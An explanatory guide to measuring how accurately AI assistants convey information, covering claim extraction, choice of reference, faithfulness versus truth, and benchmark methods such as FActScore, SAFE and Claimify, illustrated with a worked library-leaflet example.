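# Counting correctly conveyed, distorted and invented claims in AI dialogue

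## What is counted, and a short dialogue to count

Claim counting measures how accurately an AI assistant passes on information in conversation. Someone splits the assistant's answers into single statements, compares each one with a body of evidence, and labels it *conveyed*, *distorted* or *invented*. A conveyed statement reports the evidence correctly, a distorted one reports it with something changed, and an invented one has no basis in it. Most research calls both kinds of failure "hallucination", and that term causes much of the difficulty in counting them.

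### Why there is no single answer

Researchers don't agree on what to count when they measure how often an AI makes things up. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. The word meant any factual error in 40% of the papers, an error stated with confidence in 35%, output unfaithful to a supplied document in 21%, and output that contradicts itself in 4%. A model could easily improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

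The same answer can be right or wrong depending on what a checker compares it with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

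Even when everyone agrees on the errors, the error rate depends on whether it is calculated per claim or per response. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives both rates for the same traffic. For the model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, but 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. o3 therefore did very slightly better by claims but slightly worse by responses. Part of the reason is probably that o3 made more claims per response (an average of 7.7 correct ones, against 6.8), so each response had more chances to include an error.

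Other definitions differ more from what a casual reader would assume. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 therefore has a hallucination rate of 80%, although only 8 of its 100 replies were false.

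Some claims cannot be settled. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports on 85,022 claims, of which 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinations and 2,189 could not be verified for lack of evidence. The error rate is 6.5% if only the hallucinations count as errors, and 9.1% if the unverifiable claims count too.

The choice of questions matters more than any of this. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately hard questions on law, medicine, research and coding, with natural follow-ups asked by a second model. Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model at the time, had a hallucination rate of about 30% with web search and about 60% without. The same researchers note that the GPT-5 family gets down to around 1% without web search on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics. The factuality test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations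 that users had flagged for factual errors, so OpenAI warns readers not to take the results as rates for ordinary use.

Counting is still useful, but a percentage is almost meaningless until someone states what they counted, what they checked it against, and what the total was.

### Where the practice came from

Marking errors piece by piece developed in research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave annotators BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries and asked them to mark every span, meaning a run of words, that the article did not support. Three people judged each of 2,500 pairs. All four of the systems they tested, primitive by current standards, put unsupported words into more than 70% of their summaries. The figure for summaries by the BBC's own journalists was 76.9%, largely because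 they added background that the article didn't contain. Marking spans is workable for one sentence but awkward for a page of text, and Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, scored long machine-written biographies claim by claim instead. Several datasets of conversations with marked errors (BEGIN, FaithDial, FADE and DialFact) had already appeared in 2022, though they mostly treat each turn in isolation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DiaHalu*, labelled whole conversations and found a hallucination somewhere in 476 of 1,103 dialogues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, then combined claim-by-claim scoring with the research on dialogue. They split each turn into claims and check them against both a document and the claims established in earlier turns.

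### The terms

A *claim* is one statement in an assistant's turn that can be true or false, worded so that a checker can assess it on its own. "The library closes at five" is a claim, but "It closes at five" is not, because a checker can't tell what "it" refers to. Greetings and offers of further help are not claims. Opinions cause difficulty because they look like claims but no document can settle them. When Lewis and colleagues had annotators label 888 statements from dialogue turns, about a quarter fell outside the scope of checking, mostly because they were opinions.

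The *reference* is whatever the checker compares claims with. In dialogue, it can be the earlier conversation, supplied outside knowledge, or both (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*). It can also be evidence about the world.

A *conveyed* claim is one that the reference supports as stated, even if the reference words it differently. Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article as errors, and most later work follows the same rule.

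A *distorted* claim reports something in the reference but changes it. It may change a number or a name, or, more subtly, drop a condition or shift the degree of certainty. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" should be treated as different claims. That seems right, because an assistant that turns a "probably" into a flat statement has altered the information, even if it keeps every noun.

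An *invented* claim has no counterpart in the reference, whether or not it is true. An example from Ji and colleagues shows how this differs from distortion. A database record gives a hotel's name, the Pickwick, and its price range, moderate. A system distorts the record if it describes the hotel as expensive. If it says the hotel is in San Diego, it has invented a claim because the record doesn't include a city, even though the hotel may well be there.

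That last possibility is why we need to distinguish two more terms. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the supplied reference, and *factual accuracy* is truth about the world. The San Diego claim is unfaithful but might be accurate, while a claim copied carefully from an out-of-date leaflet would be faithful but false.

Finally, an *omission* is a relevant fact in the reference that the assistant left out. A method that starts from the assistant's claims will miss omissions. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own score, which a model can raise by stating fewer facts.

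(A warning about vocabulary: many published schemes use other labels. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), for instance, sorts claims into supported, contradicted and unverifiable. These don't line up perfectly with conveyed, distorted and invented. An invented claim can contradict the reference, and a distorted claim need not.)

### The steps of the count

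The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the reference.
2. Split each of the assistant's turns into claims.
3. Label each claim as conveyed, distorted or invented.
4. Follow claims across turns, looking for repeats, corrections and contradictions.
5. Check the labels, whether people or a language model assigned them.
6. Divide the errors by a stated total to get a rate.
7. Split the text more coarsely or more finely, count again, and see how far the rate moves.

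The order matters because each step inherits the decisions before it. Someone who changes the reference after labelling has to label everything again.

### The library leaflet

A small invented case makes the steps concrete. A town library has a leaflet with eight facts in it:

- The library opened in 1912.
- Ada Brook designed the building.
- The library is open Tuesday to Saturday.
- Its hours are 9 to 5.
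- Membership is free for town residents.
- Late books cost 10 pence a day.
- Fines stop at 2 pounds.
- The reading room has 40 seats.

An AI assistant with access to the leaflet answers visitors' questions. A visitor asks about opening times and how to join. The assistant replies, "The library is open Tuesday to Sunday, 9 to 5, and membership is free." The visitor then asks about late books and the building. The assistant replies, "Late books cost 10 pence a day. The building, designed by Ada Brook, opened in 1912 and won a national architecture prize."

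Both replies read well. A visitor without the leaflet would have no reason to doubt one part more than another, and might turn up on a Sunday. With the leaflet as the reference, the two replies break into seven claims:

| Turn | Claim | Leaflet | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The library is open Tuesday to Sunday. | Tuesday to Saturday | distorted |
| 1 | The library's hours are 9 to 5. | 9 to 5 | conveyed |
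| 1 | Library membership is free. | free for town residents | distorted |
| 2 | Late library books cost 10 pence a day. | 10 pence a day | conveyed |
| 2 | Ada Brook designed the library building. | Ada Brook | conveyed |
| 2 | The library building opened in 1912. | 1912 | conveyed |
| 2 | The library building won a national architecture prize. | nothing | invented |

That gives four conveyed claims, two distorted and one invented. Seven claims in two turns is typical; Lewis and colleagues found 3.9 per turn in the conversations their annotators labelled.

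The same exchange can also be scored by counting the leaflet's facts instead of the claims. Of the eight facts, four were conveyed correctly (the hours, the daily fine, the designer and the year), two were distorted (the opening days and the membership rule), and two were omitted (the 2-pound limit on fines and the 40 seats). Both counts include the conveyed and distorted items, which match one to one in this example. The prize appears only in the count of claims, because no fact in the leaflet corresponds to it, and the omissions appear only in the count of facts.

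Each of these numbers depends on a choice, and the later steps of the count are largely about making those choices explicit. The prize counts as invented because the leaflet is the reference. If a checker used evidence about the world instead, and a newspaper archive recorded such a prize, the claim would count as correctly conveyed. "Tuesday to Sunday" is one claim here, but a finer split would give one claim per day, with only Sunday wrong. A lenient checker might accept "membership is free", at least if the visitor had already mentioned living in the town. Calling the 40 seats an omission assumes that they are relevant to a question about the building, which is debatable.

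The fine is the hardest claim to classify. A late book reaches the 2-pound limit after 20 days, so "10 pence a day" is misleading for anyone whose book is two months overdue. In the table, it counts as conveyed and the limit as omitted only because the daily charge and the limit are on separate lines in the list of facts. The residence condition is on the same line as free membership, so leaving it out counts as a distortion. Someone who listed the fine as a single fact, 10 pence a day up to 2 pounds, would have to call the assistant's claim distorted too. The seven claims would then divide into three conveyed, three distorted and one invented, and the leaflet would have seven facts instead of eight, with one omission.

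## Choosing what the claims are checked against

A checker can compare claims with a document supplied to the assistant, with the conversation so far, or with any evidence the checker can find in the world. This choice comes first because the same claim can get a different label depending on which one the checker uses.

For instance, if a newspaper archive confirms the library's architecture prize, the assistant's claim is true but unfaithful, because the assistant could not have got it from the leaflet.

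The table gives the counts for the seven claims under several references. The leaflet is assumed to be accurate unless a row states otherwise.

| Reference | Conveyed | Distorted | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaflet | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The visitor's messages alone | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| The world, where the building won a national prize | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| The world, where the prize was only regional | 4 | 3 | 0 |
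| The world, where the prize was national and Sunday opening began after the leaflet came out | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Checking claims against the world instead of the leaflet removes most of them from the invented category. The leaflet has only eight facts, and a claim that matches none of them often turns out to be true or a distorted version of something true. The claims that stay invented have no counterpart anywhere, and a checker will struggle to tell them from true claims that nobody has put online, so anyone who checks against the world needs a separate category for claims they can't settle. The number of distorted claims falls if the leaflet was out of date and rises if an invented claim turns out to be nearly right.

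The second row looks absurd because the visitor only asked questions, so the conversation contained nothing to check the claims against. The conversation is still the right reference for claims about the user. If the visitor had mentioned living in the town and the assistant had then quoted a fee for non-residents, the visitor's message would show that the assistant had misreported them. The assistant's earlier turns are weaker evidence, since a repeated error could be counted as correct because it matches an earlier turn.

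### Two definitions made for dialogue

In dialogue, much of a sentence's meaning can come from the turn before it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) account for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* when they define a statement that is "attributable to identified sources". In their example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that reply alone, so they replace it with an *explicature*, a paraphrase that means the same thing but makes sense without the conversation. Here it is "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". The statement is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*", where *s* is the explicature read as of a particular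 time. A paragraph with Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) passes this test, although the listener has to do a subtraction.

Human raters apply the definition in two stages. They first see the conversation and the reply without the source, and decide whether they can understand everything in the reply. They see the source only if they can, and then decide whether it supports all of the information in the reply. Hiding the source at first keeps raters from using it to interpret a vague reply. At the second stage, a reply fails if it is misleadingly worded, lacks important context or changes even a small detail.

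The claims about Sunday opening and the prize both fail this test. A strict rater might also fail "10 pence a day" because it leaves out the 2-pound limit. The answer is always yes or no, so anyone who wants to count distorted and invented claims separately has to sort the failures afterwards.

*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 5,649 conversations between an information seeker and a bot, uses logical consequence in place of a listener. Let *K* be the set of facts supplied for a turn *u*. The turn is faithful if *K* has a subset Γ of one or more facts such that Γ ⊨ *u*, which means that *u* is true in every possible situation where everything in Γ is true.

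For the assistant's second reply about the library, Γ could contain the daily fine, the designer and the opening year. Those facts entail everything in the reply except the prize, so the reply is unfaithful. The first reply is also unfaithful, because of the Sunday opening and the missing residence condition. Neither of the assistant's two turns is therefore faithful, although four of its seven claims would pass the same test individually.

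The FaithDial rules are also stricter for the bot than for the user. The user can bring in facts from anywhere, but the bot can use only *K* and must say so when *K* doesn't contain the answer. People often don't meet this standard in ordinary conversation. Dziri and colleagues started with an older dataset in which people played the knowledgeable speaker, and found that only 20.9% of those speakers' turns were faithful. For example, one person who was given a definition of surfing replied that they loved to surf. After the turns were edited, 94.4% of a sample were faithful.

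### When the reference is wrong, divided or out of date

Both definitions assume that the source is correct, which is a problem when it is wrong. In May 2024, a search engine's AI answers recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) points out that both answers were faithful to pages the system had retrieved, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. A faithfulness count would include both as conveyed.

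Pham Van and Tran measured separately what the supplied facts implied, what the model knew and what was true. They kept each question fixed, changed only the supplied facts, and scored systems by the percentage of true answers minus the percentage of false ones. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right, and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. For any fixed way of choosing between the sources, the expected score is a straight line in π, the share of supplied contexts that are right:

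S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

With round figures of +70 for right documents and −70 for wrong ones, the system scores 56 if 90% of its documents are right and 0 if half are. It could be equally faithful in both cases, so we can't infer much about truth from a faithfulness rate unless we also know how often the documents are right.

Benchmarks differ on what an assistant should do with a wrong document. In one part of FaithEval, which tests whether models stick to the supplied text, the passage contradicts common knowledge and the correct answer is the one in the passage. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often answer from common knowledge instead, which counts as a failure. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) keeps the true answer as the correct one and counts how often a model adopts a false answer planted in the passage.

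They also found that adoption of the planted answer depends heavily on the instructions. On events from before its training cutoff, OpenAI's o4-mini adopted the planted answer 33.9% of the time when prompted to use both sources and settle conflicts by what it believed, and 87.0% when prompted to check the passage's reliability and then answer from it or abstain. On events after the models' cutoffs, the second prompt raised adoption for only one of the six models, o4-mini. FaithEval's rule would count these adoptions as successes. Anyone counting errors should therefore record what the assistant was told about which source takes precedence.

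Sources can also contradict each other. Suppose the library's website gives its closing time as 6, while the leaflet gives 5. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a study of AI systems that write reports from many web pages, counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it. Both closing times would count as conveyed, so the assistant could tell one visitor 6 and another 5 without either answer counting as an error. That rule makes sense when the documents cover different topics, but it hides conflicts between them. Under FaithEval, as *aiXamine* (2025) describes it, a faithful model should report the conflict instead of picking a side. *OpenFC* (2026) gives the checker a separate label, "Conflicting Evidence", for cases where credible sources disagree about the core of a claim. This label seems the best option for counting, since it keeps disputed claims out of both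 the conveyed and the error columns.

FaithDial's definition fails here if we take it literally. The two closing times cannot both be true, so together they entail every sentence, including the one about the prize. Someone has to resolve the conflict before applying the definition.

An assistant can avoid a dispute by naming its source, as in "the leaflet gives 5 o'clock". *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark built from social media posts, labels such claims true if the person or organisation made the statement, even if the statement is false.

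Facts also change between the answer and the check. Suppose the assistant told a visitor in May that the library was open on Sundays, but Sunday opening only began in June. A checker who looked at the library's website in July would mark a false answer as correct. The opposite error, marking a correct answer as false, is common in tests with fixed answer keys. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and found that 24% to 64% of the official answers were outdated by July 2025. One answer key still listed China as the most populous country. The older model GPT-4o-mini lost marks for up-to-date answers on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark.

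The remedy is to attach a date to each claim, as Rashkin and colleagues do, and judge it by the evidence available on that date. OpenFC's instructions include a cutoff time for evidence. *VeriFact* (2025) stores complete web pages so that later edits to the live pages can't change the labels. Recording outdated claims separately from other errors also helps. In its chatbot benchmark report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact scored timeliness separately from factuality and found chatbots presenting outdated information as current.

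### False premises and common knowledge

Users supply errors too. If a visitor asks, "What time do you open on Sundays?" and the assistant replies, "At 9", the reply fits the conversation but contradicts a leaflet that says the place is closed on Sundays. Assistants often accept such errors. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article with citations, and labelled each response by whether it agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the user pushed hardest.

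It is sensible to trust the user's messages only for facts about the user. The assistant can rely on a visitor's statement that they live in the town, but not on their assumption that the library is open on Sundays.

It is less clear when a reply has accepted a premise. *SPINE* (2026), a test of how models handle pressure from users, counts only replies that assert the false premise in the model's own voice, generally and without conditions. The reply "At 9" might not count under that rule, though it would mislead the visitor just as much. For a claim count, it seems better to write the reply out as "The library opens at 9 on Sundays" and mark it distorted.

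Common knowledge causes the opposite problem. Suppose the assistant adds that the library is closed on Mondays. The leaflet doesn't mention Mondays, but the claim follows from "Tuesday to Saturday", and *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, counts such valid deductions as faithful. Now suppose the assistant adds that the *Titanic* sank in the year the library opened. The claim is true, but the leaflet neither states nor implies it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) sets a strict rule for such cases. If the supplied text lacks the information needed for an answer, a faithful model should abstain, even if it could answer correctly from memory.

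Nobody can exclude background knowledge completely. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. It supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy. A workable rule is to allow knowledge that a reader needs to understand the reference and disallow knowledge that adds to it. Under this rule, the Monday claim is conveyed and the *Titanic* claim is invented.

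### Checking against the world by search

The best-known automatic method for checking claims against the world is SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, describe its four steps:

1. A language model splits the response into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact to make sense alone, replacing pronouns and other references to the context.
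3. It removes facts that are irrelevant to the original question.
4. It searches Google for each remaining fact, up to five times, and judges whether the results support it.

The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of supported and unsupported facts together.

SAFE reads only search snippets, the few lines of text under each result. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two true claims that SAFE counted as errors as a result. One was that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support this, but the snippets didn't make it explicit, so SAFE marked it unsupported. The other was that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations. SAFE got this wrong because the searches kept returning a snippet that put "50 nominations", the film's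 total across all awards, next to the words "Academy Awards".

Zhao and colleagues compared three methods with human judgements of 786 facts from machine-written biographies. SAFE's verdicts matched the human judgements on 84% of them. FActScore, Min and colleagues' method, matched on 70%, mainly because it checked facts against a single Wikipedia page per person. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which reads a Wikipedia page first and searches only if that fails, matched on 89%. It also differs from SAFE in other ways, including adding page titles and removing misleading text from the results, so reading full pages may not explain the whole gain.

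Snippets can also make false claims look true. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models with web search on facts that had changed after their training. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Across seven model configurations, answers based on snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. The snippet-only answers might have involved harder questions, but a more controlled test also found more errors when the model had to search. The open model Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was in its prompt.

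Older evidence suggests that using snippets instead of full documents sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Give Me More Details* (2023), annotators found enough information to verify a claim in 46% of cases with snippets and 82% with full documents, but the gap in the accuracy of their verdicts was smaller. The system in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) scored nearly as well with snippets as with longer text, and its developers note that many websites now block automated reading. Full pages are still safer where a checker can get them, which is why the checker in HalluHard reads the full text of sources.

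### Faithfulness, truth or both

Measuring only faithfulness takes little effort and is repeatable, because the evidence is one fixed document and two checkers can look at the same line. It also separates the assistant's errors from the document's. If a visitor gets the wrong closing time because the leaflet has it wrong, the library needs to fix the leaflet. But Rashkin and colleagues call verification against a known source "necessary but not sufficient", since any falsehood that the assistant copies accurately will pass.

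Checking claims only against the source also penalises helpful background. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues compared summaries written by people and by five AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one dataset, of research papers summarised for the general public, the human writers had explained the science with true facts that weren't in the papers. Their summaries scored 0.689 when the paper was the only reference, below the models' average of 0.741. Once the checkers could also use web evidence, the human score rose to about its level on the other four datasets, where people had outscored the models all along.

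Measuring only truth works for general knowledge, where users mostly want true answers and don't care where they came from. It fails when users ask about a particular document. Someone who asks what their contract requires wants the terms of that contract, and a correct statement about typical contracts doesn't help. Truth is also harder to check for local facts, because the leaflet may be the only evidence about a small library's fines.

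Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, object to the distinction because they say it treats any true statement as faithful. Most researchers don't define the terms that way, and the paper's own example shows why both are useful. If the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and a model answers 1998, the answer is true but unfaithful, and a single label would record only one of those facts.

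If resources allow, it is best to label each claim twice, once for whether it is faithful to the source and once for whether it is true. In the last row of the table above, four of the library claims are faithful and true, two are unfaithful but true (Sunday opening and the prize), and one is unfaithful and false (free membership for everyone). Checking only the three unfaithful claims against the world takes less work, but it misses any faithful claim that is false, such as "Tuesday to Saturday" if the assistant had copied it from the outdated leaflet.

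## Splitting the assistant's turns into claims

After choosing the reference, the checker turns the assistant's replies into a list of claims. The checker decides which parts of a reply can be true or false, and then how to divide those parts up. Mistakes here are easy to miss, because whoever labels the list may never look at the original reply again.

### What counts as a factual claim

The two replies about the library contain nothing but facts, which is unusual. Most assistants also greet people, sympathise, give opinions and offer more help. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, built a dataset called DDFC to separate sentences like these from the ones that need checking. They cut replies from FaithDial into sentences and had crowdworkers answer up to three questions about each:

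1. Does the sentence only express agreement, disagreement or feedback? If so, it needs no check.
2. Does it provide new information? If not, it counts as a suggestion or advice and needs no check.
3. Is everything in it the speaker's own opinion, experience, thoughts or feelings? If so, it needs no check. If not, it counts as objective information, and someone should check it.

Only 39.9% of the 1,317 sentences were objective information. Another 41.0% were opinions or personal experiences, 10.7% were agreement or feedback, and 8.4% were suggestions or advice. The share of opinions is probably lower for today's assistants, since the original conversations came from people told to be fun and engaging. Labeling the sentences is also harder than it looks, as all three crowdworkers chose the same label for only 60% of them.

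The flowchart's main weakness is that it sorts whole sentences. One speaker in the dataset doesn't know the answer to a question, but mentions that "bamboo is the fastest growing plant in the world" and bases a guess on that. DDFC labels the sentence as subjective, although the part about bamboo can be checked. Advice can also contain factual claims. "You could come in on Sunday" is a suggestion, but it implies that the library is open on Sundays.

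*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) instead looks for claims inside sentences. It defines a verifiable claim as one that describes "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as a time or place. A language model reads one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after it for context, and extracts the verifiable claims, ignoring advice, fiction and opinions. It extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies, 0.92 from replies to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 from made-up stories.

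Earlier methods were designed to extract everything. Given the same kinds of text, SAFE produced "claims" such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Three raters compared SAFE's lists with VeriScore's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. However, they had been told to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to remove. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure and runs it with GPT-5.

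Leaving opinions in the list inflates the error count. Min and colleagues examined 30 "unsupported" facts from the search assistant PerplexityAI and found that five were subjective statements, including a journalist's praise for an actor. Another was a remark that little information was available about the person, which is closer to an admission of ignorance than a factual error.

The table applies these ideas to some other things that the library assistant might write.

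| What the assistant writes | Claim to check |
|---|---|
| "Hello! I'm happy to help." | none |
| "It's a beautiful building." | none |
| "You could come in on Sunday." | The library is open on Sundays. |
| "The library probably opened in 1912." | The library probably opened in 1912. |
| "Would you like directions to the car park?" | The library has a car park. |
| "I don't know." | none, but record an abstention |
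| "The leaflet doesn't mention fines." | The leaflet doesn't mention fines. |

The existence of the car park is a *presupposition*, something a sentence takes for granted without stating. A visitor would learn from the question that there is a car park, so it makes sense to count this as a claim, even though a filter that discards all questions would miss it.

Hedged statements cause more disagreement. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) describes filters that remove speculation along with opinions and advice. Those filters are too broad for this kind of count, because an assistant can distort a fact by adding "probably" as well as by dropping it, and nobody can detect the addition if the filter has removed the statement. It is better to keep the hedge as part of the claim.

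Abstentions need to be recorded separately. Before computing a score, Min and colleagues removed responses in which the model declined to answer. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims, labels abstentions as correct because they contain nothing false. If those labels went into a count, a model could raise its share of correct claims by declining more often. But a statement about what the reference contains is an ordinary claim, even if it sounds like an abstention. For example, "The leaflet doesn't mention fines" is a false claim because the leaflet does mention them.

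### Splitting one sentence three ways

The next step after this filtering is to split the text into claims. The assistant's first reply, "The library is open Tuesday to Sunday, 9 to 5, and membership is free", states several facts in one sentence. The table shows how three methods would probably split it. FActScore and Claimify both use language models, so their exact wording would vary.

| Method | Result |
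|---|---|
| FActScore | The library is open Tuesday to Sunday. / The library is open from 9 to 5. / Membership is free. |
| Claimify | The library is open Tuesday to Sunday. / The library is open from 9 to 5. / Library membership is free. |
| MUCH | The library / is open Tuesday / to Sunday / , 9 / to 5 / , and membership / is free. |

FActScore, by Min and colleagues, splits text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They chose this unit because whole sentences often mix supported and unsupported facts, which makes a single label misleading. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences were mixed in this way.

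Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, describe how the original program works. It cuts the text into sentences, finds similar sentences that people have already split, and shows those examples to a language model, which then lists the facts in the new sentence. For each fact, the program retrieves five passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether the fact is true or false. The score for a response *y* is the share of its facts that the reference supports:

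f(y) = (1 / |A|) · Σ s(a)

Here *A* is the list of atomic facts in the response, |A| is the number of facts, and s(a) is 1 if the reference supports fact *a* and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average of f(y) across the responses in which it didn't abstain. In the library dialogue, the leaflet supports one of the three facts in the first reply and three of the four in the second, so the scores are 33% and 75%, and the average is 54%.

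The published method doesn't stop a model from raising its score by stating fewer facts, but Min and colleagues' released code includes a length penalty. By default, it lowers the score of any response with fewer than 10 facts, or roughly two sentences. That is reasonable for biographies but not for conversation. At about four claims per turn, most turns would lose marks for being a normal length, including both of the library assistant's. Anyone scoring dialogue should probably switch the penalty off by setting it to zero and report the number of claims separately.

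The original human study, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. A language model split the biographies into atomic facts, human annotators corrected the split, and a second group checked the facts against Wikipedia. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had web search.

The study shows how much the choice of claims can affect the scores. Annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt instead of checking it, but the published scores only add up if the irrelevant facts stay in the total, where they count against the model. Leaving them out would raise the scores to about 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI would gain the most because it often copied irrelevant material from its search results.

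The program's scores also depend on which models split the text into claims and check them. When Lage and Ostermann replaced the original models with open ones for both steps, GPT-4's score fell from 73.1 to 50.1, although the ranking of the ten models they tested stayed the same.

**Claimify.** Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, take more care over what a sentence means before splitting it. Their method, Claimify, has three steps:

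1. Select the sentences that contain something verifiable.
2. Resolve any ambiguity from the context. If this isn't possible with high confidence, mark the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extract nothing from it.
3. Split what remains into claims.

The library sentence passes the first step easily. In the second step, "membership" is slightly ambiguous, but the visitor had just asked how to join the library, so the context makes its meaning clear. If the visitor had asked about joining both the library and its reading group, "membership is free" could refer to either or both, and Claimify should leave it out.

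Removing ambiguous sentences is a sensible precaution, since a checker who guesses their meaning may label a claim that the assistant never made. But an assistant that often wrote ambiguously would then have fewer claims checked and might look more accurate than it is. Anyone who uses this rule should therefore report how many sentences it removed.

In **MUCH**, Dentan and colleagues split text without a language model. Their program starts a new segment at every punctuation mark or *stopword*, a very common word such as "is", "to" or "and". If several come in a row, it starts only one segment. This splits the library sentence into the seven segments in the table.

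A fixed rule gives the same result every time and takes only 0.2% as long as generating the text did. Each segment also corresponds to exact words in the reply, which isn't guaranteed when a language model writes the claims. Dentan and colleagues cite an earlier system that failed to match about 5% of its claims to the original text. The segments can also be precise. For example, MUCH isolates "to Sunday", the false part of the opening days.

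But annotators can't check a segment like ", 9" without reading the rest of the sentence, so they need the question and the full answer beside it. Many segments, such as "The library", also contain no information of their own but would count as correct, which makes the share of wrong segments hard to compare with a rate based on complete claims. Dentan and colleagues designed the program to monitor a model's uncertainty while it writes, and it is better suited to that than to counting errors in a finished conversation.

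### Making each claim stand alone

Suppose the assistant had told the visitor, "Ada Brook designed the building. It opened in 1912." If a splitter copies the second sentence unchanged, a reader who sees only that claim can't tell what "it" refers to. Rewriting the claim to stand alone, as "The library building opened in 1912", is called *decontextualisation*. The result is much like the explicature that Rashkin and colleagues use.

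FActScore doesn't reliably replace pronouns with the names they refer to. Song and colleagues found that it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty without replacing "His". SAFE rewrites the claims in a separate step, while VeriScore does this during extraction and so gives its model the neighbouring sentences.

It is less obvious how much context to add. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit. Large chunks of text are hard to check, but very small ones may lack the context a reader needs to interpret them. They propose *molecular facts*, which have to meet two criteria: *decontextuality* (how well a claim stands alone) and *minimality* (how little information the rewriting adds).

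The two criteria pull against each other. Compare three versions of the same claim:

- It opened in 1912.
- The library building opened in 1912.
- The library's prize-winning building, designed by Ada Brook, opened in 1912.

The first version contains too little information to check. The second adds just enough. The third is easy to understand, but it includes the invented prize, so a checker would have to reject it even though the date is right. If the prize also appeared as a separate claim, the same error would be counted twice.

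How much detail a claim needs depends on the reference it is checked against. "The library building" is clear to someone holding the leaflet, which describes only one library. Someone checking the claim by web search would need the town's name too. A list of claims written for one reference may therefore need rewriting for another.

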